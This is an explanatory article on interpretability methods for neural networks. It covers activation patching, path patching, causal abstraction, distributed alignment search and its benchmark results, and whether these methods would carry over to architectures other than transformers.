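# Causal abstraction and activation interventions as interpretability methods for unfamiliar neural network architectures

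## How replacing activations shows what causes a network's output

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. In one family of methods, a researcher runs the network, replaces one of its internal values with the value from a different run, and observes how the output changes. The basic version is activation patching. Two later developments build on this operation. Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm, and distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find where the network represents a variable of that algorithm.

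Researchers developed most of these methods on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all of today's large language models. But the definitions cover any network that can be written as a computational graph, so the methods might keep working if other designs, including ones that AI systems invent, replace the transformer. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on this.

### Computational graphs and activations

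A computational graph represents a network as steps (nodes) joined by edges, which carry values called activations from one step to the next. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example with two layers. The first layer applies a function f0 to the input x and adds the result to x, which gives A = f0(x) + x. The second applies a function f1 to A and adds the result to A, so the output is f1(A) + A. In a real network, an activation is usually a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it changes with the input while the trained weights stay fixed.

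No value in such a graph feeds back into its own computation. Recurrent networks, which apply the same step repeatedly, can be represented this way by giving each time step its own nodes. One network has many possible graphs, because a researcher can treat a whole layer as a single node or split it into hundreds of smaller ones without changing the function the network computes.

### What a transformer, a Mamba block and a gated recurrent unit contain

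A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer uses that vector to compute an update, then adds the update to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes the final vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and every layer's contribution.

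Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The MLP, a plain feed-forward network, processes each position separately. In the notation of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), a layer's output is the sum of its input, an attention term and an MLP term, and the MLP receives the input plus the attention term. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

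*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) replaces the transformer's attention and MLP layers with a single repeated block. Mamba is a state-space model, a sequence model that carries a fixed-size state from token to token. Each block still adds its output to a residual stream, but its computation splits into two branches. In the first, a short convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it. A selective state-space step then shrinks the old state by some factor, adds a scaled version of the current input, and computes an output from the new state. The step is "selective" because the network computes these factors from the current token, so some tokens can overwrite the state and others can leave it almost unchanged. The second branch computes a gate, a vector that multiplies the first branch's output element by element.

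On a task of copying certain tokens scattered at random among filler, Gu and Dao measured 18.3% accuracy for a plain state-space layer and 97.0% for a selective one. Mamba's state stays the same size however long the text is, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the text because attention stores something for every earlier token.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is older, from 2014, and simpler. As Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, describe it, the unit has one state vector and two gates. At each time step it computes a candidate state from the current input and the old state, and the reset gate controls how much of the old state enters that candidate. The update gate z, whose values lie between 0 and 1, then sets the blend:

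new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) likens the GRU's update gate to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. Mamba is fairly closely related to the GRU. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, Mamba's selective step reduces to the same kind of blend. Its gate then depends only on the current token, while the GRU's gate also depends on the previous state, and it blends in the input itself instead of a candidate state.

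### The three runs

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know which internal values carry the relevant information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure for finding them that uses three runs of the model.

1. Clean run. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
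2. Corrupted run. The model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records how much probability "Paris" has left.
3. Patched run. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the output of one MLP at one token, the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one from the clean run. All later steps then run as usual on the altered value.

If "Paris" becomes more probable in the third run, the transplanted activation carried information about the tower that the rest of the network uses to produce the answer. The place where the activation is replaced is called the component. The Colosseum prompt, whose run the researcher alters, is the base input, and the Eiffel Tower prompt, which supplies the replacement, is the source input. Researchers also call this operation an interchange intervention, causal tracing or causal mediation analysis.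 Repeating the third run for every component and position shows where the information matters. This takes a separate run for each one, so on large models researchers often make a shortlist first with attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients.

The usual score is the indirect effect. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, define it with the probability p of the clean answer in each of the three runs:

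indirect effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run. The effect is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60, so patching this one activation restores 60% of the probability lost by changing the landmark. An effect of 0 means no recovery, 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the patch made the clean answer even less likely than in the corrupted run. The effects of different components need not add up to 1, because a patch early in the network also changes everything computed from it.

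The term "indirect effect" comes from the statistics of medical trials. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. The drug's indirect effect is the part of its influence on the disease that comes through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. In their main example, GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% as the next word after "The nurse said that". When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept "nurse" in the input, set one component to the value it takes for "man", and measured how much the relative probabilities of the two pronouns changed. In a related experiment on attention in GPT-2 small, altering 10 heads matched the effect of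 altering all 144.

A researcher can run the same network on the same input twice, changing a single value the second time, and compute the exact effect of that change. A drug trial has to compare groups instead, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Probability is an imperfect measure, however. Networks compute a raw score for each token, the logit, and then convert the logits to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers ("Paris" minus "Rome"), which fits into the same formula. This measure can also mislead, because the corrupted run strongly favours "Rome". A patch that merely damages the network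 will lower the logit for "Rome" and look like progress towards "Paris".

### Restoring, inserting and ablating

The three runs above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run. The reverse is to insert a corrupted activation into a clean run. Restoring, or denoising, tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Inserting, or noising, tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the results can differ, using an invented circuit (a set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour). In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted input consists of random words. Restoring the head's output does not bring back the answer, because "Peace"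 is still missing. Only restoring the neuron does. Inserting corrupted values breaks the answer at the head, at the neuron and at either word's embedding, so it finds the whole circuit.

When components are redundant, restoring activations becomes more informative than corrupting them. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring one brings the answer back. Transformers do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, which makes that component look less important than it is. Restoring can also mislead, because a late activation already combines the results of everything before it. Restoring the final layer's residual stream at the last token gives a perfect score on any task, so that score is uninformative.

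Ablation is cruder than patching but needs no second input. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. One activation carries many kinds of information. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations may reflect that the text is English, that the sentence gives a location, and which landmark it names. Zeroing an activation removes all of this together, whereas patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language. Zero also has no special meaning for most activations, so ablation can put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

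The results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the subject's embedding instead of swapping in another subject, then restored hidden states one at a time. The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of embeddings. Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL with both forms of corruption. Noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16, which nearly vanished when they swapped subjects instead. Across their settings, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms and recommend swapping, but they don't claim that the noise results are illusory.

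A single patch is therefore weak evidence for a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that weren't used in the search.

### Patching a single path

Path patching separates a component's direct influence on the output from its influence through other components. An ordinary patch cannot do this because it changes everything downstream of the component. In the two-layer example, suppose f0 doubles its input and f1 squares its input. For x = 1, A is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. Replacing f0's value of 2 with 4, its value for x = 2, raises A to 5 and the output to 25 + 5 = 30, an increase of 18. Path patching sends the new value along one route at a time. If only f1 receives it, the output is 25 + 3 = 28. If only the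 final addition receives it, the output is 9 + 5 = 14. So 16 of the 18 comes through f1, and the other 2 comes directly from f0.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They gave one head its value from another input, froze the other heads at their original values, and recorded what a chosen later component would then compute. In a final run, they replaced only that component's value with the recorded one. This let them trace a circuit of 26 heads.

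Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any number of paths in an arbitrary computational graph, and used it to test a well-known explanation of how transformers continue repeated text. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, many models predict B. In the simplest version of the explanation, a head in one layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and a later "induction head" uses the mark to find the token that followed the first A and copies it. The researchers tested this in a small two-layer transformer without MLPs by feeding a different input into every path to the induction heads that was not part of the explanation. The explanation scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the two induction heads do not matter and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every example. Adding more paths through the first-layer heads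 raised the score to 48.6%, which still left more than half of the effect to other paths.

### What a probe leaves open

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it, a question Belinkov (2021) raises in *Probing Classifiers*. An early layer may retain traces of many facts about the input, and later steps may ignore most of them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that one can train a successful probe even on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

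*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) covers two models trained on both images and text. A probe could read out spatial information in both, but interventions gave different results. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction of the activations worked as the probe suggested. In one pathway of the other model, BAGEL, it did not, and intervening on a 16-dimensional subspace also had no effect specific to spatial tasks. The paper attributes this to the information there being entangled with the network's general capacity. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between the models. Probes are still useful as a first pass because sweeping a network with them takes much less compute than sweeping it with interventions.

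Patching closes the gap because it changes the activation and measures the output. If the output moves, some later step depends on that activation.

### What the operation requires

Activation patching needs a graph, access to the activations, and suitable pairs of inputs.

The graph shows which values exist and what depends on them. Its nodes can be whole layers, attention heads or single neurons. An intervention can target a node or a subspace, which is a set of directions within an activation vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats neurons and larger units as special cases of subspaces.

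Researchers need access that lets them read activations and overwrite them during a run, so they can't use this method on a model available only through a chat window. Getting this access can also take engineering work. Gu and Dao made Mamba fast by keeping its state in the GPU's small, fast memory and passing on only the outputs, so a researcher who wants to patch the state has to run the recurrence in a slower form that exposes it.

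Choosing the input pairs takes the most judgement. The two inputs should produce different outputs and differ in one controlled respect, and they should normally have the same number of tokens so that positions line up. A pair that changes the landmark will reveal the components that handle landmarks but miss those that establish that the next word should be a city, since those behave the same way in both runs. The result also holds only for the kind of input the researcher tested.

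None of these requirements involves attention. Activations can also be copied from one run into another in a network without attention heads, which is why people ask whether the methods would still be useful if other architectures replaced transformers. Vig and colleagues wrote in 2020 that much of their methodology would apply to other architectures, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state theirs for arbitrary functions, although both teams ran their experiments on transformers. Sen Sharma and colleagues have since tried the three runs on Mamba, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same normalised score to models that fill in masked tokens rather than generate text from left to right. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

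## Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Activation patching shows that later steps depend on an activation, but not what the activation represents. Suppose copying one vector from the Eiffel Tower run restores the answer "Paris". The vector might represent the tower or the next word to output. To test this, a researcher can copy it into a prompt that asks which country the Colosseum is in. The network should answer "France" if the vector represents the tower, and "Paris" if it represents the next word.

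Causal abstraction is a systematic way to test a guess about which algorithm a network implements. The researcher writes the guess as a small algorithm with named variables, states which part of the network stands for each variable, and then makes equivalent changes to the variables and their corresponding parts. If the network implements the algorithm, the two should respond in the same way.

Different algorithms can give the same answers, so checking a network's answers without intervening on its activations is not enough to show which algorithm it implements. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects, and the correct output is True when (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), that is, when both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Another keeps the identity of x1 until the final step and makes all the comparisons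 there. Both algorithms give the correct output for every input.

### The definition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each that computes its value from other variables. The equality algorithm is the high-level model and has seven variables: four objects, a left comparison, a right comparison and the output. In the network, the variables are the activations of single neurons, and the mechanisms are the weighted sums and non-linear functions that compute them.

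An alignment map assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of the network's neurons and a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. The groups don't overlap, and they leave out neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Together, the functions give a translation τ from complete states of the network to complete states of the algorithm. The map also determines a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For example, setting the left comparison's neurons to activations that mean True corresponds to setting the left comparison to True.

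The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map if, for every network intervention i that ω covers,

τ(network state after i) = algorithm state after ω(i)

For a network to implement an algorithm, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. This relation is called constructive abstraction. Exact transformation is a looser relation that does not require each of the algorithm's variables to have its own group of neurons.

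Beckers and Halpern were among the first to state constructive abstraction explicitly, in 2019, for causal models that include probabilities. Geiger and colleagues leave the probabilities out because a trained network is deterministic. They also allow some settings of a group to have no translation into a value of the variable, whereas Beckers and Halpern require every setting to have one. This suits neural networks, whose neurons could in principle take endless combinations of values that no input produces.

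The definition is general enough that *Causal Abstraction* applies it to a bubble-sort program as well as to a neural network.

### One interchange intervention, worked through

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the equality task, with triangles, squares and pentagons as the objects. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons. Under their alignment map, the first four neurons represent the left comparison and the other four represent the right one.

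On the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the algorithm outputs False. On the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), only the right pair matches, and the output is again False. The intervention replaces the left comparison's base value, True, with its source value, False. The right comparison keeps its base value, False, so the two now agree and the algorithm outputs True.

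The researcher then makes the matching patch in the network by copying the activations of the first four hidden neurons from the source run into the base run. The network passes if it outputs True. Simply copying the source run's answer would not produce True, because both original runs output False.

The copied activations stand for False because they came from an input on which the left comparison is False, so researchers don't have to specify in advance which pattern means False. If two inputs produced identical activations but different values of the variable, the alignment would fail.

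However, one match is weak evidence. The network would also output True here if the four neurons stored the identity of x1 instead, because putting a square in the first position of the base leaves two mismatched pairs. The source (square, square, triangle, triangle) distinguishes the two hypotheses. Its left pair matches, so the equality algorithm predicts that the output stays False. If the neurons store the identity of x1, the intervention has the effect of changing the base's first object to a square, so neither pair matches and the output is True.

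Three shapes and four positions give 81 inputs, and so 6,561 pairs of base and source for each comparison. Replacing both comparisons at once, each from its own source, gives another 531,441 cases. The hand-built network matches the algorithm in all these cases, single and joint.

Trained networks rarely do so well, so researchers report the share of matches, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

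IIA = interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's output / all interventions tested

If True and False are equally common, guessing scores about 50%. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. The score also depends heavily on the mix of base and source pairs. If the algorithm's output rarely changes after a swap, a researcher who picks neurons with no role in the task will get a high IIA, because swapping them doesn't change the network's answer and the unchanged answer is usually correct.

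### When a variable is spread across neurons

So far each variable has had its own neurons. Trained networks need not be so tidy. Suppose a network stores two bits, a and b, in two neurons:

h1 = (a + b)/√2

h2 = (a − b)/√2

Suppose also that the network's later layers output 1 if at least one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The base input is (a, b) = (1, 0), which gives activations of about (0.71, 0.71). The source input is (0, 1), which gives (0.71, −0.71). A researcher wants to set a to its source value, 0, and leave b at its base value, also 0. An algorithm with separate variables for a and b would then output 0.

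Replacing h1 changes nothing because it has the same value in both runs. Replacing h2, alone or together with h1, gives the complete source state (0.71, −0.71), so b changes along with a. The output is 1 in every case. No choice of neurons changes a alone, so a researcher who tested only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate representation of a.

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

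(h1 + h2)/√2 = a

(h2 − h1)/√2 = −b

The researcher replaces the first coordinate with its value from the source, which is 0, and rotates back. The neurons now hold (0, 0), which encodes a = 0 and b = 0, and the network outputs 0, matching the algorithm's output. The network stores both bits along directions that run diagonally across the neurons.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, a network that computes "a and b" after rotating its inputs by 20 degrees. The network gives the correct output for all four possible inputs but fails an interchange intervention on one of its neurons. Undoing the rotation before the swap raises interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to 100%.

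### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation, and the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns the rotation by gradient descent. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables. Choose a site, meaning the activation vector to search, such as the residual stream at one layer and token. Choose the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
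2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its source value, and store the output as the label.
3. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R, which changes the axes without stretching anything. Run the network on both inputs, express both activation vectors in the new axes, and replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector. Then convert the result back and let the rest of the network run on it.
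4. Measure the cross-entropy between the network's output and the label, and adjust R to reduce it. The network's own weights stay frozen.
5. After training, compute IIA on pairs that played no part in it.

The replacement in step 3 is

h_new = Rᵀ × (first k coordinates of R h_source, remaining coordinates of R h_base)

where Rᵀ, the transpose of R, reverses the change of axes. Several variables can each receive their own block of coordinates. Since the search covers only orthogonal matrices, it assumes that every variable occupies a linear subspace, and some networks break that assumption.

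Held-out pairs are needed because R is large enough to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, R has 16.8 million entries. The labels constrain only the network's output, so gradient descent can arrive at any subspace that produces the right outputs, regardless of what else that subspace contains.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small feed-forward network that had learned the equality task perfectly. In the first layer, the hypothesis with both comparisons reached an IIA of 1.00 with DAS, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons and 0.73 for the neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation. DAS scored at most 0.67 in the second layer and about 0.5 in the third, presumably because the network had by then merged the comparisons into an answer. The rival hypothesis, in which the network carries forward the identity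 of x1, never scored above 0.55. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, but the gap between the two hypotheses is too wide for that to explain.

They also applied DAS to BERT, an early transformer, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contained a negation that reversed the answer. In layer 9, DAS found a perfect match with an algorithm that has one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second.

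The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the word relation to see whether it split into smaller parts. It split into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was storing "taxi" and "car" in that subspace rather than the fact that every taxi is a car. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so a perfect IIA is consistent with either interpretation. The same test on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.5, so its subspace did hold the relation itself. A high IIA therefore does not guarantee that the researcher has named the variable correctly.

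### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca experiment

DAS requires a person to choose k, the size of the subspace. Trying every k for a 1,024-dimensional vector would take 1,024 separate training runs. Later in 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation.

Each rotated coordinate receives a mask value between 0 and 1, where 0.3 blends 30% source with 70% base. Two learned boundaries mark where a variable's block of coordinates starts and ends. The mask fades at these boundaries at first, but training sharpens it until nearly every coordinate comes wholly from one run or the other. For the final test, the researchers round each value to 0 or 1.

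Wu and colleagues used it on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt stated a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes if the amount fell within the range. It was right 85% of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that would solve the task and measured the best IIA for each across seven layers and a range of token positions.

| Hypothesised algorithm | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
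|---|---|---|
| Check whether the amount is above the lower bound, then finish the task | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check each bound separately, then combine the results | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Compute the middle of the range and measure the distance from it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Carry the whole range forward as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The score of 0.72 is only modestly above the random-rotation baseline of about 0.60, which uses an untrained rotation. Both algorithms that check bounds do far better than their baselines. The checks first appeared clearly around layer 10, shortly after Alpaca had processed the amount, and appeared later at the final token. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed a task accuracy of 0.85 because an intervention sometimes puts the network into a state from which it answers correctly.

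Wu and colleagues also tested whether the learned alignments transferred. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The alignment for both bounds still scored 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These transfer tests are better evidence than the headline scores, because a rotation that had merely fitted the training prompts would probably have scored worse on new ones. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the vector's dimensions.

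The method is much better at supporting a hypothesis than at ruling one out. Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A failed search proves little, because the network might store the variable in a non-linear way that rotations cannot isolate, or it might follow an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

### What a partial match means

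Most scores fall between chance and 100%, which makes them hard to interpret. An IIA of 70% could mean that the algorithm is mostly right, or that it is wrong but happens to predict the correct output in many cases. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) suggest that the network may also follow different algorithms on different inputs.

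They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, until it made no mistakes. They then used DAS at each of the 12 layers to look for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the full total. They could locate all three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, no partial sum gave a perfect match, although X + Y came closest. This fits the fact that GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so X is available when it processes Y but Z is not.

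One hypothesis scored 100% at every layer. Its only intermediate variable was the total of all three numbers, which the algorithm passes to the output. Swapping that variable amounts to swapping the whole answer, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how the network adds. A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence when the algorithm includes specific intermediate steps that could have turned out to be wrong.

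A combined causal model assigns each input to one of several algorithms. It might add X and Y first when X is 3 or less, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and otherwise use the trivial algorithm, which computes the total in one step. Pîslar and colleagues search for the assignment greedily. They set a minimum IIA, find the nontrivial algorithm that meets it on the largest set of inputs, assign those inputs to it, and repeat with the remaining inputs. When no nontrivial algorithm meets the minimum, the inputs that are left go to the trivial one. The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial algorithms.

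They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 short logical formulas. At layer 10, when they required an IIA of 100%, single algorithms covered at most about half of the formulas, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the requirement to 80%, single algorithms covered every formula, so combining them did not increase coverage.

These gains should be discounted somewhat. The greedy search starts from the best single algorithm and only adds to it, so a combination can never cover fewer inputs than that algorithm alone. The search also assigns inputs to algorithms based on which interventions succeeded, and the inputs in each group need not have anything in common. A combined model would be more convincing if someone could state the rule that sorts the inputs and confirm it on new ones.

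### How well DAS works on transformers

Early papers each used their own tasks and measures, which made results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to fix this. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find circuits. The other tests how well they locate a given variable, using four open-weight transformers ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

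In the multiple-choice task, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. The benchmark uses input pairs that separate these two variables. For example, the base might have options A to D with the fourth correct, while the source has options W to Z with the second correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base, while replacing the answer letter should make it answer X.

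Other tasks concern facts about cities and the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Replacing this carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer to 32.

The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Whole vector" means copying the entire activation vector, and "selected neurons" means learning which neurons to copy, without rotation.

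| Variable | Whole vector | Selected neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (multiple choice) | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Position of the answer (multiple choice) | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
| Position of the answer (school science questions) | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
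| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Carried 1 in addition | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. The average includes layers where the network has not yet computed the variable or no longer uses it, so the figure in brackets better indicates whether the variable exists in any layer. The score of 100 for the answer letter is less impressive because copying the whole vector also scores 100. The position of the answer is a harder test, where DAS scores 91 and copying the whole vector scores 68.

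The answer should change on the half of the prompts about the swapped attribute and stay the same on the rest, which are about a different attribute, so an intervention with no effect would score around 50. Compared with that baseline, DAS isolates a city's continent fairly well but its country only weakly.

DAS does worst on the carry variable. In Gemma-2 2B, its IIA averaged 31 across layers and reached 35 at the best layer, while copying the whole vector gave 29 and 35, so Mueller and colleagues judge the results for that model to be at chance. They suspect that Llama does better because its tokenizer keeps a multi-digit number as a single token, whereas Gemma's splits it into digits. Perhaps neither model uses a carry variable, or perhaps they store it in a non-linear form, and a low IIA from DAS can't distinguish between these possibilities.

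The comparison also favours DAS because it builds its directions using the algorithm's predictions. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of features from a network's activations without using those predictions. Even when the researchers used the algorithm to select among these features, the results were generally no better than with ordinary neurons. For the position of the answer in the multiple-choice task, the selected features scored 58 on Llama, against 66 for neurons.

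A later competition on the same benchmark produced higher scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. The simpler version passes the rotated features through tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. On Llama, it raised the average score for continent from 75 to 84, for country from 58 to 70 and for language from 63 to 72. The more elaborate version, which adds a small neural network, did about as well on cities and raised the score for the answer's position in the multiple-choice task from 77 to 81.

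Better training helped with facts about cities but not with the carry, the hardest variable. On Llama, the tanh version averaged 53 for the carry, against 54 for ordinary DAS, and both reached 65 at the best layer. Arad and colleagues also want more controls before anyone trusts the gains, because a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can locate variables that the network does not contain.

All of these results relied on people who knew roughly where to look in a transformer. For the city tasks, Mueller and colleagues searched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the city's name. For the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, they used attention heads that earlier researchers had identified in GPT-2 small. DAS needs only a vector it can rotate, but in an unfamiliar network someone or something has to propose the vector and the algorithm.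 The table below lists what a person supplies and what the search finds.

| Ingredient | What a person supplies | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The variables and the rules connecting them | An IIA for each proposed algorithm, but no new algorithms |
| Site | A list of layers, token positions or other components to try | The best-scoring site on the list |
| Subspace size | The number of dimensions in DAS; nothing in Boundless DAS beyond the training settings | The number of dimensions in Boundless DAS only |
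| Class of maps | The decision to search rotations or some wider family | The particular map within that class |
| Input pairs | Base and source inputs that separate the hypothesis from its rivals | Nothing; the algorithm computes the expected outputs |

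## Three views on relying on these methods for new architectures

Researchers have already used some interpretability methods on networks other than standard transformer language models. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues list four that people have adapted, "with varying success", to Mamba, to a recurrent language model called RWKV and to models that handle both images and text. The four are steering vectors (directions added to the activations to shift the model's behaviour a particular way), tuned lenses (trained maps that turn a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next token), knowledge editing and tests of circuits. The study of circuits itself moved in the other direction, beginning in convolutional networks, which process images, and reaching transformers later.

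*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats whether a method carries over to a new architecture and whether its findings do as separate questions. A method can work on the new architecture even if what it found on the old one does not hold there. Most researchers in the field study only transformers, so they rarely learn which of their observations are specific to transformers. The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, knowledge of transformers would help people guess what a network with a new architecture has learned.

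There are at least three views on how much protection these methods would give if the architecture changed. Each view is partly a reconstruction, because the works behind them mostly address related questions, such as how to compare existing designs.

### Generality as real protection

The case for relying on these methods starts from the definition of a causal model, which requires only variables and their mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the mechanisms determine the graph, so nobody has to specify it separately. Y is a parent of X if changing Y changes X for at least one fixed setting of the other variables. For example, if X = max(Y, Z) and Z is fixed at 3, changing Y from 1 to 2 has no effect on X, but changing Y from 4 to 5 does, so Y is a parent of X.

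Any deterministic network fits this definition, whatever its parts are, because the program that runs the network determines which values depend on which. A researcher who received a new design from an AI system, with no diagram or documentation, could in principle work out its graph from the program.

The framework even allows models with loops. Geiger and colleagues simplify a model of bubble sort that handles lists of any length into a looping model whose resting state is the sorted list. But their definition of an interchange intervention covers only models without loops, so a researcher would have to unroll a looping network into time steps before applying one.

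Access to a network's activations matters as much as the definition. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks, where researchers can measure and set every small variable exactly, with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can. Researchers have this advantage because networks are programs, so it would also apply to a new architecture as long as they could still access the activations.

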